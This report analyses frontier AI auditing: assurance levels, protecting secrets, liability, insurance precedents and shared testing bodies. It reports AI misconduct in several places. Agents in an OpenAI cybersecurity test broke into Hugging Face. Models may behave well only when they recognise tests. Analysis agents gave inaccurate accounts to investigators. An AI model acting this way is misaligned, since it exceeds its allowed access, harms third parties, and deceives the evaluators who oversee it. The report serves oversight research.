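Length alone doesn't bring an audit to a higher level. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research would work inside the company for four months, which is long enough for AAL-2. But Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that the company may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. An auditor who meets only selected employees will find it harder to learn whether the company follows its own policies.

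### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that novices who used its model without safeguards did no better on a set of biology tasks than novices with a search engine. It also claims that the model in that trial is the one now on sale, and that the company runs no more capable model internally.

At AAL-1, the auditor puts its own biology questions to the model, reads the developer's account of the trial and interviews a few key employees. This could reveal that the model plainly gives expert help, or that the account contradicts the company's stated policy. An audit of a few weeks would leave little time to repeat a trial with human participants. The auditor has to trust that the trial happened as described, that the version it received is the one on sale, and that no stronger model exists.

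An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests and compares statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. It also reads the records of the release decision and asks staff in different departments how they made it. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose careless work and selective reporting. The auditor still assumes that the records it didn't sample resemble those it did, and that the developer is not actively deceiving it. It therefore cannot rule out that the developer has deliberately hidden a stronger model.

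At AAL-3, the auditor can follow all major training runs as they happen and check them against the company's use of computing power. A large undisclosed run would show up as computing power that the known runs don't explain, so the auditor can now test the third part of the claim. The auditor has to trust that the monitoring equipment works, that nobody tampered with the chips before delivery, and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

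AAL-4 replaces most of that trust with physical and mathematical checks. Through a technique called hardware attestation, the chips supply evidence of which programs they ran. Separate teams verify the results. Inspectors arrive unannounced and may take sample chips apart to look for tampering. These checks still rely on well-studied encryption methods and on the assumption that nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade them.

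The auditor would then know that the developer had reported its trial honestly. But no amount of access to the company's buildings would settle the separate scientific question of whether the trial predicts what a determined novice could do with the model over several months.

### The transparency-security trade-off

AAL-4 takes its standard of proof from arms control, where inspectors assume that the other side may cheat. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms treaties are rare, even though arms races are costly, because an inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. If no inspection can do both, a state may prefer to pay for the arms race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI.

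How severe this trade-off is depends on two properties of the technology. One is how easily inspectors can distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones, because they have to look more closely if they cannot tell from a distance. The other is how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy, because a close look at a highly integrated technology reveals a great deal besides compliance.

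A data center looks much the same whether the model being trained there is safe or dangerous, so an auditor needs logs, code or weights, which are the developer's most valuable commercial secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that an agreement against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) has a better chance, because such a project would stand out from ordinary AI work and no economy yet depends on superintelligence.

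Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about inspections that focus on the thousands of specialised chips used in AI development. He expects that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes developing private, secure and affordable ways to inspect the chips, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could extend quickly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, also argues that verification must protect legitimate commercial interests as well as state secrets.

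A company risks less from a leak than a state does, because it may lose customers but won't lose a war, and it can sue an auditor who breaks a contract. But no court can retrieve model weights once thieves have copied them. Leaking some details would also endanger the public, such as a record of which questions a safety filter fails to stop. A developer that refuses access by citing public danger may therefore have a sound reason, or it may be protecting a trade secret, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

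### Ways to shield secrets

The simplest remedy is to bring a few vetted people to the developer's offices. Companies negotiating a merger do something similar with "clean teams", who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Evaluators also take precautions. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels of confidentiality, gave each unreleased model an animal codename and let only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. It also checked the backgrounds of new staff and practised answering awkward questions with them.

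These measures reduce the risk of a leak but do not remove it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. In some cases, export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing the material at all.

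A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor run analyses on them remotely. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, because the auditor can do almost everything except copy the model. However, this arrangement can expose the auditor's test questions to the developer, and the questions lose their value if the developer trains the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests.

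Secure enclaves could protect both the developer and the auditor. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor that runs a program without letting anyone else read its contents, so the developer would not see the auditor's questions and the auditor would not see the model's weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, these trials have so far involved only small systems not in commercial use. Enclaves also require every party to be online at the same time.

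With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would prove mathematically that a given model achieved its score, without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues expect that both these proofs and enclaves will have to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Even an efficient proof would confirm only that the score was calculated correctly. It could not show that the test was a good one or that the developer had disclosed all its models.

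For now, a developer that wants to give deep access to a large commercial model has to rely mainly on remote tools, contracts and vetted people.

### Six days inside OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much work even a narrow question can take. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the resources this took.

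The three investigators planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set, for a total of about 1,300. If they had stopped after two days, they would have seen just over a fifth of the transcripts. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

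The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is within the cost range that Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 audit, and it comes to more than $20,000 per investigator per day on site.

Most of the computing was used for AI analysis, because many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched the material and wrote well over a thousand pages about it. METR found that the agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They were still certain that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI.

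The investigators had to take other things on trust. They could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and barred even its own researchers from using it. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and relied on its word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. After leaving the premises, they could not recheck uncertain details in the data. To protect trade secrets, OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

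The investigation covered seven agreed questions about one incident. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another. An audit of the whole company would have to include such matters.

### When a passed test proves little

In the earlier example, an audit revealed a developer's quality exactly. Real tests are much less reliable, partly because some models can recognise them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models had become so aware of their situation that evaluators were losing the ability to see how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research had a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in tests, but it may have behaved well because it recognised them.

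Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in five has a dangerous tendency, that a test catches 90% of those models, and that every safe model passes. Out of 100 models, 82 pass, and two of them are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only nine of the 20. Then 91 models pass and 11 of them are dangerous, so the chance that a model is dangerous after a pass is about 12%. The audit costs the same, but buyers learn far less from it, and careless developers can more easily obtain a pass.

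If a model can recognize tests, the case for relying on queries is weaker. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query results necessarily match how a system behaves in practice, but this isn't true of a model that behaves differently when tested. Access to the model's internal activity might show that it is hiding an ability, but developers have more reason to refuse this access than any other kind. Test recognition therefore makes the same degree of confidence harder to reach.

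An accurate result may also fail to apply to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that moving from a single model to a complete product adds sources of variation, and moving to several agents working together adds more. Brundage and colleagues note that in ordinary operations, a developer may connect a model to a new tool or relax a filter, which changes what the product can do even though the weights stay the same. They add that the developer may also give one customer a version with weaker safeguards that the auditor never saw.

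Auditors therefore have to repeat their work. A developer that released six models a year and bought an AAL-1 audit for each would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, close to the estimated cost of continuous oversight at AAL-3.

The tests still have value. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Both work for organisations that carry out such research, but developers that rely on their own tests face the same scientific problems and have an additional reason to report good results.

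### Which claims are cheap enough to check

An electric kettle is much easier to test than a frontier model. A laboratory can buy one, measure how hot the handle gets and whether any current leaks, and apply the result to every kettle of the same design. The kettle behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Testing it reveals few secrets, because a rival can already buy one and take it apart.

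Some claims about AI developers are fairly easy to verify. An auditor can check who can log in to a system, or whether a filter stops a fixed list of questions, without seeing the weights. But verifying that a company has no hidden training runs requires years of access to its most valuable information.

Better ways to protect secrets could increase demand for audits even if buyers valued safety no more than before. In the earlier example, with c = 10 and buyers paying for a quarter of safety quality, only developers above 80 on the scale bought an audit. If half of that cost came from exposing secrets and an enclave removed that half, c would fall to 5 and the threshold to 40. The share of developers buying an audit would rise from 20% to 60%.

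So far, developers have mostly behaved as this reasoning predicts. Several have let outsiders query unreleased models, but white-box access to closed models had not been tried by the start of 2026. Weak demand could also explain this pattern, since OpenAI gave unusually wide access after the Hugging Face incident, when it had more to gain from an independent account. Other things being equal, audits are more likely to be adopted when a claim is cheap to check and the developer can protect its secrets. Audits of data security and of models' answers should therefore spread well before audits of weights, training records or a company's total use of computing power.

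## When do liability and insurance create demand for audits?

Customers have little reason to pay for safety that mainly protects strangers. Liability law could give developers a reason to invest in it by making them compensate the people they harm. If a developer buys insurance, the insurer takes on part of that cost and may want an inspection before selling a policy. Insurers began seeking such inspections for steam boilers in the 1860s and for electrical equipment in the 1890s.

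### How liability rewards precaution

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires, a standard called due care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey by a Harvard professor of law and economics, describes negligence as the dominant rule. Courts use strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as work with explosives.

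In theory, both rules lead to the same amount of care. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm h. The chance falls as spending rises. Society's expected cost is then

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, the company pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so it adds a precaution whenever the precaution prevents more expected harm than it costs. Under negligence, the court sets due care at the amount of spending that minimizes the sum of precaution costs and expected harm. The company spends exactly that amount, since spending less would make it liable and spending more would gain it nothing.

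An audit is a precaution against accidents if the developer corrects the faults it finds. Under strict liability, an audit saves the developer money only by preventing accidents. Under negligence, it can also help prove that the developer was careful. Shavell shows that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful companies were, companies may take more care than the law requires, as a margin of safety. A report from an auditor the court trusts could provide the same protection more cheaply.

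Under negligence law, a court can only require precautions it can observe and evaluate. A judge may be unable to tell whether a developer should have given an auditor access to a model's weights or spent the money on better filters. In that case, negligence law gives the developer no reason to make the right choice. Strict liability does give it a reason, because the court only has to establish what harm the developer caused.

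Under a negligence rule, careful companies can also do too much of a dangerous activity, because they pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. Liability gives a developer that meets the standard of care no reason to hold back a model whose remaining risk outweighs its benefits.

Liability matters most when a product harms people who aren't its customers. It matters less when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they will pay less for a dangerous product even without liability.

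### Why a developer may ignore part of the harm

Both rules work well only if injured people sue and the company can pay them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds the company's assets, y, and the chance of a lawsuit after an accident, q. Under strict liability the company now minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If the harm exceeds the assets, or if some victims never sue, the company takes too little care.

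Suppose, purely for illustration, that an audit costs $50 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion harm from 0.10% to 0.08%. If the developer would have to pay for the harm in full, the audit saves it an expected 0.02% × $500 billion, or $100 million a year, so it buys the audit. If victims could collect only $100 billion, the audit saves the developer only $20 million, so it declines, even though the audit would have prevented $100 million of expected harm.

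The chance that victims sue and win has the same effect as a limit on assets:

| Most that victims can collect | Chance that they sue and win | Yearly saving from the audit | Does the developer buy it for $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 100% | $100 million | Yes |
| $500 billion | 50% | $50 million | It breaks even |
| $250 billion | 100% | $50 million | It breaks even |
| $100 billion | 100% | $20 million | No |
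| $100 billion | 50% | $10 million | No |

A high stock-market value does not solve the problem of limited assets, because a developer's share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims tried to collect.

Lawsuits may fail or never start when harm is hard to trace to its source or spread over many people, as Shavell finds in environmental and health cases. If criminals use a model to steal a few dollars each from a million people, few victims will find it worthwhile to sue. If a terrorist makes a pathogen after consulting a model, the victims' lawyers have to identify the model and then show that it made a difference, because a company is liable only for harm that would not have happened without its model. The developer could reply that the terrorist would have succeeded with a search engine, and much of the evidence for or against that claim would be in the developer's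 records.

A negligence rule can partly make up for a developer's limited assets. Suppose courts would treat the $50 million audit, and the corrections that follow, as due care. If a developer with $100 billion in assets skipped the audit, it would face expected damages of 0.10% × $100 billion, or $100 million a year. With the audit it would face none, so it would buy the audit even though it couldn't pay for the whole harm. Victims would bear the remaining expected harm of 0.08% × $500 billion, or $400 million a year. This result also assumes that courts know which audit to require, which is doubtful while frontier AI auditing is so new.

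In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) weighs the possibility that companies can't pay for the harm they cause, or are never sued for it, against whether companies or regulators know more about the risk and how much liability and regulation each cost to run. He concludes that regulators should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. By this reasoning, liability is a fairly good reason to audit a model for errors that cost an identifiable customer a few thousand dollars, but a much weaker reason to audit it for catastrophic risks.

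A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Some laws therefore require people to hold minimum assets or liability insurance before they start a risky activity, and Shavell (2005) analyses how such requirements affect those who could not pay in full for the harm they cause. For frontier AI, such a requirement would make more money available to victims, but only if an insurer agreed to sell the policy.

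### Hartford Steam Boiler

Steam boilers in the United States exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, according to the company history of the insurer HSB. Many factory owners thought of explosions as acts of God. In 1857, several young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a discussion group, the Polytechnic Club, and often debated the problem. They reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer, and that insurance would both encourage owners to accept inspections and guarantee the quality of the work, since an insurer that missed a crack would have to pay for the explosion. On June 30, 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people, club members helped found the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB.

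Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* traces boiler inspection and insurance to Britain, where steam users in Manchester formed an association to inspect boilers in 1855, a year after a disastrous explosion. The association did not pay for losses. In 1859 a British company became the first to add an insurance policy to the inspection.

Hartford's founders had little data, and Fitch believes they set their first rates largely by judgment. They charged between 1% and 1.5% of the insured amount each year. A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of coverage paid about $40. By 1913 the average rate had fallen below 1%.

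Several features of boilers made this possible. Thousands of similar boilers were in use, and they exploded often enough for insurers to learn which kinds were dangerous. The causes, such as corrosion or an overloaded safety valve, were physical faults that a trained inspector could find. For decades the usual policy limit was only about $5,000 per boiler, so a single explosion was unlikely to ruin the insurer.

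Inspection was the main part of the service and took about half of the premiums. In February 1869, Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous, according to the company report printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with his hammer and broke a hole through it. The company refused to insure any boiler until the owner had put it in good repair. It had its own money at stake and inspected more closely than the law required. It complained that state and city laws required only a test with water under pressure, which did not detect internal corrosion.

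Even with inspections, the largest losses remained unpredictable. In 1905 an explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property, fifty times the usual limit on one boiler. Fitch thought the timing and cost of such a disaster were as impossible to gauge as those of an earthquake. He recommended the best possible inspections as a safeguard.

Insurance also left out some of the most dangerous boilers. Railway locomotives had exceptionally heavy losses, including explosions that wrecked tracks and nearby buildings, but most were uninsured. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, eventually took control of their design and inspection. Fitch reports that explosions then became noticeably rarer, though he had only a year or two of figures.

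### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Builders had run miles of untested electrical wiring close to walls of plaster and jute, and the insurers remembered the 1871 fire that had burned down much of the city. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston. UL (2019), a history published by the organisation Merrill founded, attributes the insurers' decision to sell policies at least partly to his inspections.

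Merrill's employer, an association of fire insurers in Boston, had already rejected his proposal to create a general system for testing electrical goods. In Chicago, he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with money from two regional insurers' organisations. It had two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. On March 24, 1894, he tested a type of asbestos paper and found that it resisted fire but did not insulate against electricity. The next year his team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

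The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute. The laboratory incorporated as Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901, and in 1906 it introduced a label for products that passed. Its inspectors visited factories to check that goods on the assembly line matched the sample in the laboratory. In 1917 UL separated financially from the insurers and began to rely on fees from manufacturers. They had to pay whether their products passed or failed, and about half of the products passed.

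By then the label was valuable to manufacturers. UL issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923. Insurers had paid for the laboratory when few manufacturers had a reason to, and they still received bulletins listing the products that passed. Fire insurers had an unusually strong interest in these results because they paid for damage to an insured building whatever had started the fire. They could also learn something about every building that used a particular wire from a single test of that wire.

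The insurers' influence also shaped what the laboratory looked for. By UL's own account, its early work on fire prevention helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos slowed the fires that insurers paid for, but it also caused deadly lung disease, which fire insurance did not cover. AI insurers would have a similar reason to look for faults that lead to claims under their policies and overlook others.

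### Can insurers price the risks of frontier AI?

A business that uses an AI product for a limited task faces risks somewhat like those of a boiler owner. The product may quote a wrong price, leak a file or stop working for a day. Such losses are usually small and should happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. The business itself suffers much of the damage, so it has a reason to buy insurance.

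Insurers have no record of past losses from catastrophic failures of frontier models, and developers replace their models every few months. Many customers rely on the same model, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. A model's hidden tendency to deceive is also harder for an inspector to find than a corroded metal plate. The harm could exceed the funds of any one insurer, a problem nuclear insurers dealt with by forming pools.

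Insurers have so far reacted mainly by limiting their exposure. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, released optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The wording defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition would include the main product of every frontier developer.

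Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* adds that some insurers go further and refuse to pay any claim that involves the use or development of AI.

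Despite these exclusions, Jones Day (2026), another law firm, expects that cyber policies and professional liability policies for technology companies may still cover some AI losses. Fenwick, also a law firm, reports that some insurers now cover AI explicitly, although exclusions are more common. The exclusions may also help a specialist market develop. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* cites Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, who considers them an important step towards defining and pricing the risk. Once general policies no longer cover AI, a specialist insurer can sell that cover separately and require an audit as a condition.

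The AI Underwriting Company is trying to build such a business. It combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, much as Hartford combined insurance with inspection. But AIUC-1 covers agents that businesses use, which are the more insurable part of the problem. An insurer could not use it to judge whether a developer's next training run was safe.

Miles Brundage predicts that companies insuring businesses against interruptions and companies insuring AI developers will both demand audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. "Insurance moves fast," he said. Insurers have moved fast in 2026, but mostly to add exclusions to their policies. The AI Underwriting Company, which would profit if Brundage's prediction came true, is among the funders of his institute.

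An insurer would probably worry less about the price of an audit than about how often it might have to pay a large claim. Suppose it charged 1% a year for $100 million of cover and spent half the premium on inspection, roughly as boiler insurers did. It would have $500,000 a year for inspection, enough for an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels.

Brundage and colleagues also think insurance fits the operational risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI, because unclear policies discourage both specialist cover and attention to the risk. They also want governments to buy AI only from frontier developers with explicit cover for AI risks. A business that knows its policy excludes AI has a reason to prefer an audited model, because it will bear any losses itself.

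The insurers of the World's Fair also considered refusing cover at first, then hired an inspector. The fair's organisers wanted insurance badly enough to accept stricter inspections, but a frontier developer has no such need for catastrophe cover if it can raise money and sell its model without it.

### Legal protection in exchange for an audit

Some reformers would encourage developers to get audited by offering them protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. A government would set the safety results it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, has a similar plan for "independent verification organizations". Developers that chose to be certified by one of these licensed bodies would be partly protected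 from certain kinds of liability. A body that failed to deliver the results the government wanted could lose its licence. The idea reached the California legislature in a bill, SB 813.

Scholl, a critic of both plans, points out in the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on the developers that pay them, whereas Fathom's could do little except withhold certification and lose the client.

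Under these plans, officials would not need to write detailed tests for a technology that changes every few months, and specialists could develop better ones. Freedman argues that separating the technical work from government would "insulate the facts" from politics. Developers would also gain protection from lawsuits, and victims might lose little. If nobody could collect most of a $500 billion loss, an audit that makes the loss less likely may be worth more to the public than the right to sue. This argument is much weaker for ordinary harms, where victims can often recover their losses.

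The main danger is that a shallow audit would give developers broad protection. In the invented example, suppose again that victims can collect at most $100 billion, and that certification halves this amount. A shallow audit costs $1 million and does not reduce the risk. A deep audit costs $50 million and cuts the yearly chance of harm from 0.10% to 0.08%. The developer is strictly liable, and victims always sue.

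| Developer's choice | Cost of audit | Expected damages | Developer's total cost | Expected harm to the public, before damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Shallow audit with protection | $1 million | $50 million | $51 million | $500 million |
| Deep audit with protection | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million | $400 million |
| Deep audit without protection | $50 million | $80 million | $130 million | $400 million |

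If only the deep audit earns protection, the developer buys it and the public is safer. If either audit earns protection, the developer chooses the shallow one, and the public faces the same risk but receives less compensation for harm. The developer also has less reason to take other precautions, because a safety measure that cuts the chance of harm by another 0.02 percentage points now saves it $10 million in expected damages instead of $20 million.

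Scholl thinks shallow audits would prevail over thorough ones, because he expects verifiers to do only what the government requires and then compete on speed and cost. He doubts that penalties would stop them. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. He also doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers. People who buy a building don't want it to burn down, but some buyers of AI might see light checking as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

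His objection is strongest if a law treats every certificate alike. A legislature could instead offer more protection for audits at higher assurance levels, and none for kinds of harm the auditor did not examine. It would also have to withdraw the protection when the developer changed its model significantly. Such a law would be harder to write and enforce, and developers would lobby for the version that is easiest to comply with.

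### Audit findings as evidence

An audit can also make a developer more vulnerable in court. Suppose an auditor reports that users can easily get around a filter, and the developer releases the model anyway. If someone is later hurt, the victim's lawyers can try to obtain the report and use it to show that the developer knew about the fault. Without an audit, they would have to prove that the developer should have known.

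The evidence an audit gives victims could outweigh the benefit of a safer model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that victims can collect up to $100 billion but have only a 20% chance of winning if the developer was never audited. With a 0.10% yearly chance of harm, the developer's expected damages are $20 million. An audit leads it to correct some faults, which lowers the chance of harm to 0.08%, but the report also lists faults that remain, which raises the victims' chance of winning to 40%. Expected damages rise to $32 million. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against an audit that its engineers want.

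The effect should be strongest for developers that expect an auditor to find faults they do not intend to correct. A developer that corrects every serious fault has less to fear, and the report may help its defence. Negligence law could therefore encourage careful developers to seek audits and discourage careless ones from doing so. It could also encourage narrow audits, because an auditor can't document a fault in something it did not examine.

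Keeping audit reports out of court would remove this fear, but victims would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect a company only for faults it corrected promptly.

### Auditors' own liability and safe harbors

Auditors also risk lawsuits. A developer might sue over an honest report that led customers to leave or its share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers, and that their possible liability may be out of proportion to their fees. If an auditor earned $500,000 for a job that carried a 1% chance of a $100 million judgment, its expected loss would be $1 million, twice the fee, and it would sensibly refuse the work. Auditors might therefore avoid the most dangerous systems, which most need independent examination.

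Fire insurers had the same worry about product testing. When UL and the National Board of Fire Underwriters were separating their finances, C. F. Shallcross, a board official, wrote to Merrill that the board should avoid becoming a party to lawsuits, and mentioned disputes over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment.

Researchers who test models without a contract face other risks. Developers' terms of service restrict misuse, and a researcher trying to break a safeguard may do much the same things as a criminal. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue, and fear of this may prevent useful work.

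Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors for auditors and researchers, which are legal protections for people who meet stated conditions. Testers would have to act in good faith, follow published rules, report faults responsibly, and not steal or misuse sensitive information. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over authorised tests and from losing their accounts. If someone later disputed their conduct, the testers would have to show that they had met the conditions.

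These conditions matter because fear of lawsuits can also make auditors more careful. Blanket immunity would protect an auditor that approved a dangerous model after hardly looking at it. If the developer also had legal protection because it passed that audit, injured people might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn against this gap and would make auditors' protection depend on established professional practice, which is difficult while the field is still developing its standards.

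Developers can offer part of this protection without legislation. They can publish permission for certain kinds of testing, provide a channel for reporting faults and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws. But a developer can waive only its own right to sue, so an auditor could still face claims from investors who relied on its report or from people the model harmed.

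## Why would competitors build a shared testing body?

No insurer yet has as strong a reason to pay for tests of frontier models as fire insurers had to pay for Underwriters Laboratories. The developers themselves might pay for a shared body because it could test more cheaply than each developer can alone. It could also protect their collective reputation, which one developer's accident can damage for all of them.

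A shared testing body would save developers from duplicating work. Each needs much the same virology questions, trials with beginners and secure access for testers, and the shared body could design these once.

The second gain depends on outsiders blaming the whole industry for one company's failure, and there are signs of this in AI. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a news summary by the law firm Fladgate, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited a break-in at Hugging Face by rival OpenAI's agents in an essay urging all frontier developers to slow down. But a failure can also send customers to a competitor, and a developer that expects to win those customers has less reason to help prevent it.

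The main obstacle is free riding. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the consequences often fall on the industry as a whole rather than on individual firms. A firm that does nothing still benefits from the care its rivals take.

### An example with five developers

In this example with invented figures, five developers each decide whether to buy an audit. An audit costs the developer 4 and saves it 3 by finding some faults before they do damage. It also benefits each rival by 2, because an accident that would discredit them all becomes less likely. A developer that audits alone therefore loses 1.

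If k rivals buy audits, a developer that also buys one ends up with

3 − 4 + 2k = 2k − 1

and a developer that refuses ends up with 2k.

| Rivals that audit (k) | Developer audits | Developer refuses | Developer refuses and pays a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Without a penalty, a developer is always better off by 1 if it doesn't buy an audit, so nobody buys one and everybody ends up with 0. If all five bought one, each would gain 7. A penalty greater than 1 makes buying an audit worthwhile whatever the others do, so all five buy one and nobody is penalized.

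Sharing the cost can have the same effect. Suppose 2.5 of the cost of 4 goes on designing the tests and 1.5 on running them. If two developers split the design work, each pays 1.25 + 1.5 = 2.75, which is less than the 3 that an audit saves, so they have a reason to go ahead even without a penalty. If all five share, each pays 2 and gains 9. But members must be able to keep the tests from developers that didn't contribute. Otherwise each would rather wait for the others to design the tests and then run them for 1.5.

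A penalty for refusing also achieves little if the body cannot tell a real audit from a sham. Suppose a developer can buy a superficial audit for 0.5 that finds nothing and helps nobody. It then avoids the penalty and loses 0.5 on its own audit instead of 1. If all five do this, each ends up with −0.5 instead of 7. Economists call this kind of slackness moral hazard. A related problem is adverse selection, in which careless firms are especially keen to join because membership makes them look careful.

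One large company may have so much at stake that it acts regardless of what the others do. In the example, a developer would do this if its own audit saved it more than 4. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965, and it could explain why a few prominent developers have started most of the joint work in AI.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public reaction kept American nuclear companies from expanding for three decades, including those that had run their plants well. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. An executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) explained that the industry knew "we sink or swim together".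 *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's in-depth account of what followed, treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation.

Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and at least another week writing their report. INPO posted useful lessons, without the plant's name, on a private website for the whole industry.

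INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year its president met the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the result to the others immediately. Jim von Suskil, who oversaw nuclear operations at the utility NRG Energy, told Claims Journal that executives challenged one another about their decisions and plans to improve. At dinner, in front of all the conference guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

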